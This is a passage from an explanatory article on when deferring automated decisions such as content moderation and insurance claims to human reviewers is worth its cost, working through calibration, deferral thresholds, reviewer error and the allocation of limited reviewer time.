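# When human review of automated decisions is worth its cost

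## What does it mean to defer an automated decision?

Deferral means passing a case from an automated system to a person, who then makes the decision. Organisations use it where they must decide very large numbers of similar cases, such as which posts to remove from a social media platform, which insurance claims to pay, or which patients in a screening programme need a specialist. Software can settle most of these cases in seconds for almost nothing, but it makes mistakes, and a few of them are serious. A person might prevent those mistakes, but a person's time costs far more. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, and according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), even thousands of reviewers could not look at them all. An organisation that wants human judgment in such a system therefore has to choose which cases to defer.

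### One post and one claim

Suppose that someone posts a photograph of a street fight with a sarcastic caption. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that a machine learning model predicts whether the post contains violence that the platform's rules forbid. Separate software, called enforcement technology, uses the prediction to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a review team, or else leaves it up. Most posts never reach the team. According to Meta (2024), a post usually either clearly breaks the rules or clearly does not, and people review the ones whose sentiment, language or imagery is hard to judge. The sarcastic caption could easily put this post among them. Meta is also using software for some of this review. Large language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies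 on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times.

A dog owner files a claim with Lemonade, an American insurer that sells through an app, for a vet's bill. She uploads the receipt and records a short video about what happened. The company's claims bot can pay or decline such a claim within seconds. The bot passes the claim to a human expert if it has no authority to settle it or if something about the claim raises concern, and it picks the expert by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. At the end of 2025 Lemonade automated roughly 55% of its claims. The other 45% should not all count as doubtful cases, since the bot also hands over clear claims that it has no authority to settle.

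The system can accept a case (leave the post up, pay the claim), refuse it (remove the post, decline the claim) or defer it to a person. The person's examination of a deferred case is called a review, though for a suspicious insurance claim it is usually called an investigation. The deferral rate is the share of all cases that go to people.

A score, written p, usually sorts cases into the three groups. It estimates the probability that a case should be stopped, meaning that the post breaks the rules or the claim is not valid. Two thresholds then turn the score into an action. Murić and Minton (2026) call this a double-threshold policy in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. With thresholds at 20% and 80%, a vet's bill with a score of 4% gets paid, a post with a score of 97% comes down, and the street fight, at 55%, goes to a reviewer. Ideally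 the thresholds sit at the two ends of the deferral band, the range of scores in which review is worth its cost.

The reviewers' workload depends on where the scores fall as well as on the thresholds. Murić and Minton observe that most scores from their software, which decides whether two records refer to the same thing, lie close to 0 or 1. In such a system, even a wide band between the thresholds sends few cases to reviewers. If the scores cluster in the middle, the same thresholds could send reviewers more cases than they can handle.

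### Calibration

A threshold of 80% makes sense only if a score of 80% means something definite. A system is calibrated when its scores match actual outcomes, so about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% turn out to be cases that should be stopped. The table shows invented figures for two systems scoring the same 1,000 posts, 320 of which break the rules. The two systems assign each score equally often, though not always to the same posts.

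| Score (p) | Posts with that score | Violating posts, calibrated system | Violating posts, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 80 (16%) |
| 30% | 200 | 60 (30%) | 70 (35%) |
| 50% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
| 70% | 100 | 70 (70%) | 55 (55%) |
| 90% | 100 | 90 (90%) | 65 (65%) |

A platform that removes every post with a score of 90%, without review, expects 10 of those 100 removals to be mistakes, but with the overconfident system 35 are. At the low end of the scores, it lets through 80 violating posts where it expected 50. These errors can't be detected from the scores alone, so someone has to check a set of cases and compare the results with the scores. The set has to include cases that the system decided alone, or the top and bottom rows stay empty. One way to get such cases is an audit sample, a random selection of automatically decided cases that people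 review afterwards.

Researchers plot such tables as reliability diagrams, with the score on one axis and the observed frequency on the other, so a calibrated system follows the diagonal. They often summarize the diagram with one number, the expected calibration error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) defines this as the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases at each score. The overconfident system in the table has an expected calibration error of 8 percentage points.

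That one number can mislead. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, measured how well each model's confidence in its verdicts matched how often they were right. The calibration error ranged from about 13 percentage points for OLMo-2-7B to about 37 for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo did best on this measure but missed the largest share of harmful items. Llama flagged too much, and its error was only 3 points on harmful items but 73 on harmless ones. Both are small, older models, so the result is better evidence about the measure than about the moderation systems companies run today. The test also compared two ways of getting a confidence score from a model, reading off the probability it assigns to its answer and asking it to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The ratings were coarser but better calibrated for every model.

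A score can also be well calibrated without being useful. A system that gave all 1,000 posts in the table a score of 32% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone choose which posts to review. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that one can treat a model as uncalibrated for practical purposes when its scores cluster in a narrow range, whatever its calibration error.

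Engineers can repair a miscalibrated score after training by fitting a curve that maps old scores to observed frequencies, but this cannot separate cases that share a score. If a model gives 40% both to harmless jokes in one dialect and to real threats in another, any new number that replaces 40% will be wrong for both. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) analyses this limit for language models and reports experiments in which more accurate confidence estimates did not always lead to better decisions about what to review.

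*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, because the available information does not settle the answer or because the type of model is too simple to capture the pattern. Or it may be novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data, such as a new slang term or a new type of fraud. A good model will tend to give ambiguous cases middling scores, but a novel case may get any score, including a very confident one, so some systems run a separate filter for unfamiliar cases before cases reach the main model.

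### Two kinds of error

Such a system can wrongly let a case through or wrongly stop one. The loss from the first error is a, and the loss from the second is b. For the post, a is the harm a forbidden image does to the people who see it, and b is the loss to the author and the audience when a legitimate post disappears. For the claim, a is roughly the money paid out on an invalid claim, while b is harder to estimate because it includes the customer's unpaid bill, the resulting complaint and perhaps the loss of the customer.

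Meta publishes estimates relevant to both errors. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so eight or nine in every hundred were wrong. For the opposite error, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of what people view that breaks a given rule. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter. Wrong removals look much rarer as a share of all posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts them at less than 0.1% of everything posted in a quarter, but people post hundreds of billions of items in that time, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The count of wrongly removed posts also includes those that human reviewers removed, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), so these figures cover the whole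 operation and not only automated decisions.

With only one threshold, an organisation can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If a platform removes posts more readily, it leaves up fewer bad ones but also takes down more good ones. Deferring some decisions to a person can avoid this trade-off, but someone then has to review them. Deferral may also treat the two errors differently. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the insurer's software for small food-spoilage claims in Australia escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers, so a customer there should not lose a valid claim because of the software alone.

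Human reviewers make both errors too. They wrongly stop a share α of acceptable cases and wrongly let through a share β of unacceptable ones. Murić and Minton set α and β to zero to simplify the mathematics. Real reviewers are sometimes tired, hurried or short of context, so a review removes only part of the expected loss.

### What a review costs

The review cost, c, is the full cost of one review, including the harm from delay. Suppose a moderator earns $24 an hour and spends two minutes on a post, which comes to 80 cents in wages. If training, supervision, software and idle time add 50 cents, and the harm from delay adds 70, c is $2. Reviewing an insurance claim that needs phone calls or a visit to a garage costs many times more.

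Published figures rarely isolate c. Lemonade states that its cost per pet insurance claim fell from $65 to $14 as the business grew, but that is an average that includes claims settled by a bot. A claim handled by a person presumably costs more.

Delay is easy to overlook because it isn't a payroll expense. While a post waits for review, it either stays visible and any harm continues, or it stays hidden and a legitimate author loses the audience. Cases often spend most of the wait in a queue. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* reports that a simple claim for spoiled food could take four days or more after a storm because the claims teams were busy with more complicated losses. Each case added to the queue makes others wait longer.

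Some of the cost falls on the reviewers. Former contract moderators in Kenya described post-traumatic stress and pay as low as $1.50 an hour, according to HuffPost Greece's *Meta*. Whether c includes that harm depends on whose costs you count. A company that counts only its own will underestimate the cost of review.

### Appeals, and approval of every case

An appeal also brings a person into an automated decision, but only after the decision has taken effect, as when someone asks a platform to reconsider a post it has removed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that people can appeal unless there are extreme safety concerns, and that the company restores posts it removed by mistake. Under the more automated system that Meta began to introduce in March 2026, people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content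 enforcement with AI* (2026). By the time an appeal succeeds, though, part of the loss has already happened. An announcement of a Tuesday meeting is of little use if the platform restores it on Thursday. Appeals also tend to miss errors that benefit the customer, because someone whose valid insurance claim was refused has a reason to complain, while someone who was paid for an invalid claim does not.

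Deferral also differs from having a person approve every case. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with content moderation. Under human oversight, the moderator sees each message along with the machine's decision and accepts or overrules it. In a system that learns to abstain, either the machine or the moderator decides each message, and separate software chooses which.

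Allianz has used both arrangements. When it launched its food-spoilage system in Australia in July 2025, seven software agents checked the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, calculated the payment and wrote a summary. A claims professional then made every payout decision. In its German pet insurance, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 with no person involved. If a person must approve every case, automation can save money only by making each review shorter. Deferral saves money by skipping most reviews, so it depends much more on choosing the right cases to review.

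### The question

Three fields have studied how to choose which cases a person should review. Statisticians have studied classifiers that can abstain since at least 1970, when C. K. Chow and Martin Hellman published early work on them. Economists who study auditing ask which claims or tax returns are worth investigating when the people who file them may be lying and can adjust to the chance of being caught. More recently, machine learning researchers have worked on learning to defer, which means training a system on data about how well it and human reviewers each decide.

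*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) shows why the choice of which cases to leave to people matters even when the software is better than they are. The test case was diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%. Dividing the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images but did far worse than its average on a small group. Leaving the easy images to the algorithm also freed doctors' time, so several could examine each hard one. Because the experiment held total human effort fixed, it did not test whether that effort was worth paying for.

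Comparing policies requires putting errors and reviews on the same scale. With thresholds at 20% and 80%, the calibrated system from the table leaves up 500 posts, of which 50 break the rules, removes 100, of which 10 are acceptable, and defers 400. If reviewers never err, this policy costs 50a + 10b + 400c, and full human review costs 1,000c. Full automation with a single threshold at 60% costs 160a + 40b. Any of the three could be the cheapest, depending on a, b and c, and many other policies are possible, with different thresholds or more effort on some cases than on others. The goal is to find the policy with the lowest total cost of errors and reviews, given that reviewers have limited time and make mistakes of their own.

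## When is human review worth its cost?

A review is worth its cost, c, when the expected loss it prevents is larger than c. Calculating that loss requires the score p, the loss a from letting a bad case through and the loss b from stopping a good one. Most of the examples below concern a platform where leaving up a violating post costs $10, removing an acceptable one costs $4 and a review costs $0.50.

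### Deciding without a reviewer

Suppose that the scores are calibrated and that the platform has no reviewers. If it leaves a post up, it loses a with probability p, so its expected loss is ap. If it removes the post, it loses b with probability 1−p, so its expected loss is b(1−p). It should take the cheaper action, which makes the expected loss without review

min(ap, b(1−p)).

For a post with a score of 10%, leaving it up costs $1.00 on average and removing it costs $3.60, so the system leaves it up. At 60%, leaving it up costs $6.00 and removing it costs $1.60, so removal is better. The two actions cost the same when p = b/(a+b), about 0.286 here. This is the best single threshold for full automation, and it is below 50% because missing a violation costs more than a wrongful removal.

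The expected loss is also highest at that score, where it equals ab/(a+b), or about $2.86, compared with $2.00 at a score of 50%. When error costs are unequal, the posts that most need review therefore differ from those that are hardest for the software to classify.

### What a perfect reviewer is worth

A reviewer who never errs replaces the expected loss with the review cost. Review therefore pays when c is less than both ap and b(1−p). The first condition gives p > c/a, and the second gives p < 1−c/b. Together they give the deferral band:

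c/a < p < 1−c/b.

In the example, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.875. Below 0.05 the platform expects to lose less than 50 cents by leaving the post up, and above 0.875 it expects to lose less than 50 cents by removing it.

As the cost of review rises, the band narrows from both ends until they meet at c = ab/(a+b), which is $2.86 in the example. Above that cost, no post is worth reviewing, however uncertain the software is. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) derives the same band and limit.

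Zwart also works backwards from a system's existing rule to the costs that would justify it. With perfect reviewers, the thresholds of 20% and 80% in the street-fight example are right only if c/a and c/b both equal 0.2, which means each type of error costs five times as much as a review. If a review costs $2, the platform is acting as though each error costs $10. Managers who have never put a price on a wrongful removal can use this method to check whether they agree with the price their thresholds imply.

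### Chow's rule

If both errors cost the same, we can use that cost as the unit, so a = b = 1 and the band becomes c < p < 1−c. This is Chow's rule for two classes, which C. K. Chow set out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, a person should see every case with a score between 20% and 80%. If a review costs more than half as much as an error, no case should go to a person, because deciding by coin toss would cost less on average.

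Chow had worked on the problem since the 1950s, when engineers were building machines to read printed characters that were often smudged or worn. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, minimised either the expected cost of the machine's decisions or the error rate for a fixed rejection rate. The second method suits an organisation that knows how many cases its staff can review but can't agree on what an error costs.

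The rule only requires a score to fall on the correct side of each threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, scores of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision because both are above 80%. It therefore makes sense to check calibration most carefully near the thresholds.

The limit of one half applies only to decisions with two possible answers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies when language models that moderate content should escalate to a person, uses a baseline in which a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, and also tests ratios of 0.4 and 0.9. For a calibrated yes-or-no decision with equal error costs, review would never be worth its cost at 0.64 or 0.9. With several possible labels it sometimes could be, because the software's best guess may be wrong more than half the time.

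### Reviewers who make mistakes

If the organisation follows the verdicts of reviewers with error rates α and β, its expected loss after a review is

c + βap + αb(1−p).

The second term is the expected loss from violations the reviewer misses, and the third is the expected loss from acceptable posts the reviewer removes. Comparing this sum with ap gives the lower end of the band, and comparing it with b(1−p) gives the upper end:

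- lower end: (c + αb) / (a(1−β) + αb)
- upper end: (b(1−α) − c) / (b(1−α) + βa)

With both error rates at 10%, the lower end is 0.90/9.40, or about 0.096, and the upper end is 3.10/4.60, or about 0.674. The highest review cost worth paying also falls, to (1−α−β)ab/(a+b), because reviewers leave a share α+β of the loss in place at the score where the loss without review is greatest.

| Both reviewer error rates | Deferral band at c = $0.50 | Highest c worth paying |
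|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 to 0.875 | $2.86 |
| 10% | 0.096 to 0.674 | $2.29 |
| 20% | 0.148 to 0.519 | $1.71 |
| 30% | 0.207 to 0.397 | $1.14 |
| 40% | 0.276 to 0.297 | $0.57 |

Missed violations mostly lower the upper end of the band, while wrongful removals mostly raise the lower end. If reviewers miss 10% of violations but never remove an acceptable post, the upper end drops from 0.875 to 0.70 and the lower end hardly changes. If they remove 10% of acceptable posts but never miss a violation, the lower end rises from 0.05 to about 0.087 and the upper end hardly changes.

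Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test before treating a patient, and Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the two thresholds for that case in 1980. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives these thresholds in a form that matches the formulas above. The test takes the place of the reviewer, with 1−β as its sensitivity and 1−α as its specificity. The factor 1−α−β is the Youden index, a standard measure of a test's quality. A reviewer who removes posts at random has an index of zero, so their review has no value.

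*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* argues that a medical test makes sense only if its result may change the decision. The same is true of human review. Suppose a post has a 98% chance of breaking the rules according to its score, and a reviewer with 10% error rates finds it acceptable. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it breaks the rules is still about 84%, far above the removal threshold of 28.6%. The platform should remove the post despite the reviewer's finding, so the review wasted money.

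Following the reviewer in such a case would do harm even if the review were free. When c is zero and the error rates are 10%, the band runs only from about 0.043 to 0.783, and outside it the reviewer's mistakes do more harm than the software's.

These formulas assume that reviewers are equally accurate at every score. That is unlikely, since a post that confuses the software may also confuse people, while an obvious violation is easy for both. The values of α and β should therefore come from cases that the system would defer. An average over all posts would probably overstate reviewers' accuracy in the middle of the band.

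### When the cost of deferring depends on the case

Deferral can cost more for some cases than for others. If a post stays visible while it waits for review, the delay does most of its harm when the post breaks the rules. Suppose that deferring an acceptable post costs $0.50, that deferring a violating one costs $1.50 and that reviewers never err. The upper end of the band falls from 0.875 to 0.70, the same as when reviewers missed 10% of violations, because missing a tenth of violations at $10 each also adds an average of $1 to the cost of deferring a violating post.

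*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies a more general version of the rule to robots controlled by a language model. The robot can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and a table gives the loss from each action for clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe instructions. The loss is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the chance that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%, refuse it when that chance is below 40%, and ask in between.

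Derner tested the rule on written instructions with three small language models. On household tasks, the average loss was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the three comparison methods, one of which stated the loss values in the prompt. In two new kinds of workplace, without any refitting, the rule did significantly better in 9 of 18 comparisons and significantly worse in none. Derner chose the loss values, so the experiment tests whether the rule achieves a given set of priorities and can't show that the priorities are right. The results suggest that calculating the thresholds outside the model works better than telling the model the loss values and relying on it to apply them.

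### Stakes as well as uncertainty

The band varies from case to case because a and b do. Suppose an insurer receives two claims, an $8,000 bill for a dog's surgery and a $20 bill for tablets, and an investigation costs $50 and always reveals the truth.

The surgery claim has a 5% chance of being invalid, so paying it without investigation loses $400 on average. If wrongly declining it would cost $2,000, declining loses $1,900 on average, so an insurer that can't investigate should pay. A $50 investigation removes the $400 loss, and would be worth its cost even if the chance of being invalid were as low as 0.6%. The software is much less certain about the tablets claim, which has a 50% chance of being invalid. But paying that claim loses only $10 on average, so a $50 investigation isn't worth its cost.

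Review is most valuable when both possible errors are expensive, as with a large claim from a customer who may be honest and badly needs the money. If either error is cheap, review can save only a little, because the limit ab/(a+b) is always lower than both a and b. Suppose a post would do $10,000 of damage if it broke the rules, but removing it by mistake would cost only $4. The platform should then remove it on slight suspicion, and a review can never save more than $4.

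*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar argument about checking the answers of language models. It ranks answers for review by how likely they are to be wrong, how much damage they could do, what the check costs and whether a reviewer could do anything about the error. When reviewers could check 20% of answers, this ranking and one based on risk alone were nearly tied on the benchmark's measure of exposure to wrong answers. The fuller ranking did better on a second measure because it caught different errors, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

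### A programme of one million posts

The same calculation works for a whole programme. Suppose the platform receives 1,000,000 posts a month, which fall into three groups. The costs are still $10, $4 and $0.50, and reviewers make each kind of error 10% of the time.

| Posts | Score (p) | Best decision without review | Loss per post without review | Loss per post with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
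| 940,000 | 0.005 | Leave up | $0.050 | $0.903 |
| 40,000 | 0.30 | Remove | $2.800 | $1.080 |
| 20,000 | 0.98 | Remove | $0.080 | $1.488 |

Without review, the platform loses $47,000 on the low-scoring posts, $112,000 on the middle group and $1,600 on the high-scoring posts, or $160,600 in all. Reviewing only the middle group lowers the loss on that group to $43,200 and the total to $91,800. Reviewing everything costs $921,780, nearly six times the loss without review.

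All of the $112,000 comes from wrongful removals. Full automation removes all 40,000 posts in the middle group, including 28,000 acceptable ones, because at a score of 30% removing a post is slightly cheaper than leaving it up. Reviewers cut those wrongful removals to 2,800, but they also let through 1,200 violating posts that the software would have removed. Review is still worth its cost because preventing 25,200 wrongful removals saves $100,800, while the extra violations cost $12,000 and the reviews cost $20,000.

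Reviewers' pay is only part of the cost of reviewing every post. Even if all one million reviews were free, the total would be $421,780, more than twice the cost of full automation. The low-scoring group contains 935,300 acceptable posts, and reviewers who wrongly remove 10% of them would take down 93,530. That error rate is tolerable on doubtful posts but far too high for ordinary ones. Reviewers would surely do better on ordinary posts such as holiday photographs, but they would have to be extremely accurate to improve on software that is right 99.5% of the time.

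### Fixed costs

Reviewing the middle group saves $68,800 a month before fixed costs, which are those that don't depend on the number of reviews, such as a manager's salary, an office, a licence for the review software and the work of keeping the written rules up to date. If fixed costs are $50,000 a month, the net saving is $18,800. At half a million posts a month with the same mix of scores, the saving before fixed costs would be $34,400, and the team would lose money. The break-even volume is about 727,000 posts a month.

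These costs are easy to leave out. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which compared language models with people at moderating videos, calculated the human cost by multiplying review time by an hourly rate. That may be reasonable for an experiment, but a company that planned a review team this way would budget too little.

Fixed costs should affect whether the platform has a review team, but not which posts the team reviews. Spreading $50,000 over 40,000 reviews would add $1.25 to each and raise c to $1.75. The band would then shrink to between about 0.229 and 0.402, so the team would not review a post with a score of 0.15. Yet reviewing that post adds only 50 cents to spending and lowers the expected loss from $1.50 to $0.99, including the 50 cents. Training and supervision costs belong in c only to the extent that they grow with the number of reviews.

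### Where the saving disappears

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows where the saving from reviewing the middle group reaches zero.

| What changes | Break-even without fixed costs | Break-even with $50,000 of fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| Review cost (c) rises from $0.50 | $2.22 | $0.97 |
| Loss from a missed violation (a) falls from $10 | $2.89 | $7.52 |
| Loss from a missed violation (a) rises from $10 | $67.33 | $25.67 |
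| Both reviewer error rates rise from 10% | 39.7% | 18.1% |

Once the team has fixed costs to cover, the programme has only a small margin. Either a review cost of $1 or a reviewer error rate of one in five would eliminate the saving. If the estimate of c leaves out delay, or α is measured in a training exercise with easy posts, a loss could look like a profit.

Review can also stop being worthwhile when violations do more harm. If a missed violation costs $30, automatic removal of the middle group still costs $2.80 per post, since it lets no violations through. The cost of review rises to $1.68 per post because each violation that reviewers miss does more damage. The saving from review falls to $44,800, which no longer covers the fixed costs. If a missed violation costs about $200, the low-scoring posts become worth reviewing, because one in 200 of them breaks the rules. But there are 940,000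 of these posts a month, and just above that threshold the saving on each would be tiny.

Better software can also make human review not worth its cost. If a new model sorted half of the middle group confidently and correctly, reviewing the other half would save only $34,400, less than the review team costs. The platform would still be better off because it would make fewer mistakes to begin with. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compared models by putting prices on mistakes, delay and abstention. On difficult mathematics questions, slower reasoning models were more economical once a mistake cost more than one cent. They recommend using the most powerful model available for work that matters, because its price is small compared with the cost of its errors.

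The reviewer could also be software. The formula for the loss after review needs only c, α and β, so it applies equally to a person or a program. Suppose that a stronger model costs 5 cents per post and makes each kind of error 15% of the time on the middle group. The loss per post is then $0.92, against $1.08 for people who cost 50 cents and err 10% of the time. The model would give the lower loss until its error rates reached about 17.8%. These rates would have to be measured on the posts that the first model found hard, because the two models may well make mistakes on the same posts.

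### When the scores are wrong

All of these thresholds assume calibrated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposed a separate threshold for each class to compensate.

The cost of a bad score depends on the true probability. In the overconfident system described earlier, only 65% of the posts that scored 90% broke the rules. A platform with 10% reviewer error rates would remove these posts without review, although 65% is just inside the band where review is worth its cost. The platform would lose about 11 cents per post, because review saves little at that probability. With perfect reviewers, the same mistake would cost 90 cents per post.

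*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured the effect on a real model. A wrong answer cost 1, and answering every question without review cost 0.306 per item. Recalibrating the scores and then choosing one cut-off saved up to 0.028 per item compared with one cut-off on the original scores, with the largest saving when a review cost 0.15. Keeping the original scores but choosing a separate cut-off for each group of items worked almost as well, so an organisation can use whichever method is easier to maintain.

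Scores can also be too coarse. Confidence scores for language models often come from asking the model the same question several times and counting the votes, but the votes are often unanimous. Derner found that for two of six model configurations, a rule that used only the vote never let a robot carry out a clear instruction, because even a unanimous vote did not raise the confidence score enough to pass the threshold. Adding graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk solved the problem.

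### Choosing thresholds by simulation

Murić and Minton fix the number of cases that people can review and look for the thresholds that perform best within that limit, instead of assigning costs to errors. They simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores near 0 or 1. They tested 30 lower thresholds between 0.01 and 0.50 and 30 upper thresholds between 0.50 and 0.99, running each of the 900 pairs 100 times. The simulation assumed that scores were perfectly calibrated and that reviewers made no mistakes.

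The main measure of the results was F1, which combines precision (the share of stopped cases that should have been stopped) with recall (the share of bad cases that the system stops). When equal numbers of scores clustered at each end of the range, the highest F1 possible with 20% of cases reviewed was about 0.93. Further review raised F1 by less and less. Precision rose sharply with a small amount of review and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually.

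Murić and Minton then applied the method to their own record-matching software, which produces very confident scores. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of cases, and approaching 0.99 with fewer than 5%. They had no correct answers to compare with, so they calculated these figures from the scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. The result shows how little review such a system would need if that untested assumption holds.

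The framework's formal objective is to maximise the number of bad cases that either the software or a reviewer stops. This can't determine the upper threshold, because a bad case above the lower threshold counts as stopped whoever handles it. A platform could achieve a perfect result by removing every post without review. Murić and Minton attribute the upper threshold's little effect on this measure to how the scores are distributed, but it follows from the measure's definition. F1 avoids the problem because it penalises wrongful removals.

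They also report that a system with mostly high scores, which they describe as more confident, needs less review than one with mostly low scores. But the two sets of simulated scores are mirror images, with the same number of cases near 50%. F1 differs between them because it ignores correctly accepted cases, so it tends to be higher when bad cases are common. This matters a great deal for a platform where nearly all posts are acceptable.

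In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues object more generally to using accuracy or F1 to judge systems that can defer. Neither measure accounts for how bad an error is in a particular use. They argue that choosing a model by its accuracy treats a wrong answer as no worse than an abstention, and can lead a company to pick a model that does more harm than good.

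Murić and Minton's curves can still help an organisation that knows its costs, since they show what each amount of review would achieve. But assuming perfect reviewers greatly affects how much review appears worthwhile. With error costs of $10 and $4 and a review cost of $0.50, about 60% of the cases in their balanced simulation fall inside the deferral band if reviewers never err, but only about 28% do if reviewers make each kind of error 10% of the time.

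## How should limited reviewer time be divided among cases?

The break-even rule assumes that the platform can always buy another review at cost c. But only a limited number of reviewers work on any given day. If more cases pass the test than they can examine, the platform has to choose among cases that are all worth reviewing.

### Gain per minute

Suppose the reviewers have 1,000 minutes a day between them. Reviewing a doubtful text post takes half a minute and gains $2.20 by reducing the expected cost of errors. Reviewing a doubtful video takes three minutes and gains $6. The video has the larger gain, but a reviewer could examine six text posts in the same three minutes and gain $13.20. The platform should therefore rank cases by gain per minute, which is $4.40 for the text post and $2.00 for the video.

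| Kind of case | Cases a day | Minutes per review | Gain per review | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text posts | 600 | 0.5 | $2.20 | $4.40 |
| Images | 400 | 1 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Videos | 300 | 3 | $6.00 | $2.00 |
| Comments | 1,000 | 0.5 | $0.25 | $0.50 |

Working down this list, the team spends 300 minutes on text posts and 400 on images, which leaves 300 minutes for 100 of the videos. The total gain is $2,920 a day. If the team started with the largest gain per review instead, it would examine all 300 videos, only 100 images and no text posts, for a gain of $2,050 a day.

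Reviewers spend the last minutes of the day on videos, so one more minute would gain another $2.00, and a minute spent on anything else gives up $2.00. That $2.00 is the shadow price of reviewer time. Any case that gains less than that per minute should stay with the software.

The shadow price also helps a manager decide how many reviewers to hire. By the figures given earlier, a minute of a moderator's time costs about 65 cents in wages and overheads, so hiring more staff is worthwhile at a shadow price of $2.00. Hiring should stop when the team has 1,600 minutes a day, enough to cover all the text posts, images and videos. The next minute would go to comments, where it would gain only 50 cents, less than it costs.

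Until the new staff arrive, the platform should charge reviewer minutes at their shadow price when it calculates the deferral band. Suppose the error costs are $10 and $4, as before, and the reviewer never errs. At $2.00 a minute, a half-minute review costs $1.00, and the band runs from 0.10 to 0.75. A one-minute review costs $2.00, and the band shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.50. If a post takes longer than about 86 seconds to review, it isn't worth reviewing at any score. Two posts with the same score and stakes may therefore deserve different treatment because one takes longer to read.

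Ranking by gain per minute can fail when single cases use up a large part of the available time. Suppose a reviewer has three minutes left in a shift and can review either a text post or a video. A reviewer who follows the ranking will choose the text post and leave two and a half minutes unused, although reviewing the video would gain more. This hardly matters for a team that handles thousands of posts, but an investigator who can take four large insurance claims a week should compare combinations of claims instead.

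### How much effort a case deserves

A doubtful post could go to a stronger model, then to a reviewer for a brief look, then to a second reviewer, and finally to a specialist for a full investigation. Each step should reduce the expected loss by more than the step costs, and how much it can reduce depends on how much loss remains after the earlier steps.

For the earlier post with a score of 30%, a 5-cent check by the stronger model, which has 15% error rates, lowers the expected loss from $2.80 to 87 cents. The chance of a violation rises to 71% if the model flags the post and falls to 7% if the model clears it. Without that check, a reviewer with 10% error rates would have lowered the expected loss by $2.22. After the check, the same reviewer lowers it by only 34 cents on a flagged post and 26 cents on a cleared one, even if the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, so neither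 review is worth 50 cents.

If a missed violation costs $100 and a wrongful removal $40, one review with 10% error rates leaves an expected loss of $5.80. A second review by an equally good reviewer lowers that by just 18 cents, because when the two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the chance of a violation returns to the original 30%. But they disagree about 18% of the time, and a third review then lowers the expected loss by $22.20. Together, the second review and the occasional third lower the expected loss by $4.18, for an average cost of 59 cents. A platform that judged the second review without counting the later steps it makes possible would stop too early. For an ordinary post, where the stakes are a tenth as large, the same procedure lowers the expected loss by only 42 cents and isn't worth its cost.

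All of this depends on reviewers making different mistakes. Suppose instead that half of each reviewer's errors come from posts that mislead everyone on the team, such as sarcastic posts in a dialect none of them speaks. The next table compares three cases for the high-stakes post, with a third review whenever the first two disagree.

| Reviewers' mistakes | How often two reviewers agree | Final error rate | Loss removed | Added cost |
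|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 2.8% | $4.18 | $0.59 |
| Half shared | 91% | 5.8% | $2.46 | $0.55 |
| All shared | 100% | 10% | $0 | $0.50 |

If reviewers all make the same mistakes, a second review won't catch the first reviewer's errors. They will also agree most often in that case, so a manager who judges quality by agreement could mistake shared errors for accuracy.

A reviewer who speaks the dialect or an investigation that gathers new evidence would help more than another ordinary review. Suppose an investigation costs $6 and is always correct, and more ordinary reviews would add nothing. If the first reviewer found a violation, the remaining expected loss is $8.24, so the investigation is worth its cost. If the first reviewer found none, the remaining expected loss is $4.55, which is less than the investigation would cost, so the platform should leave the post up without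 investigating.

### Reviewers with different skills and limits

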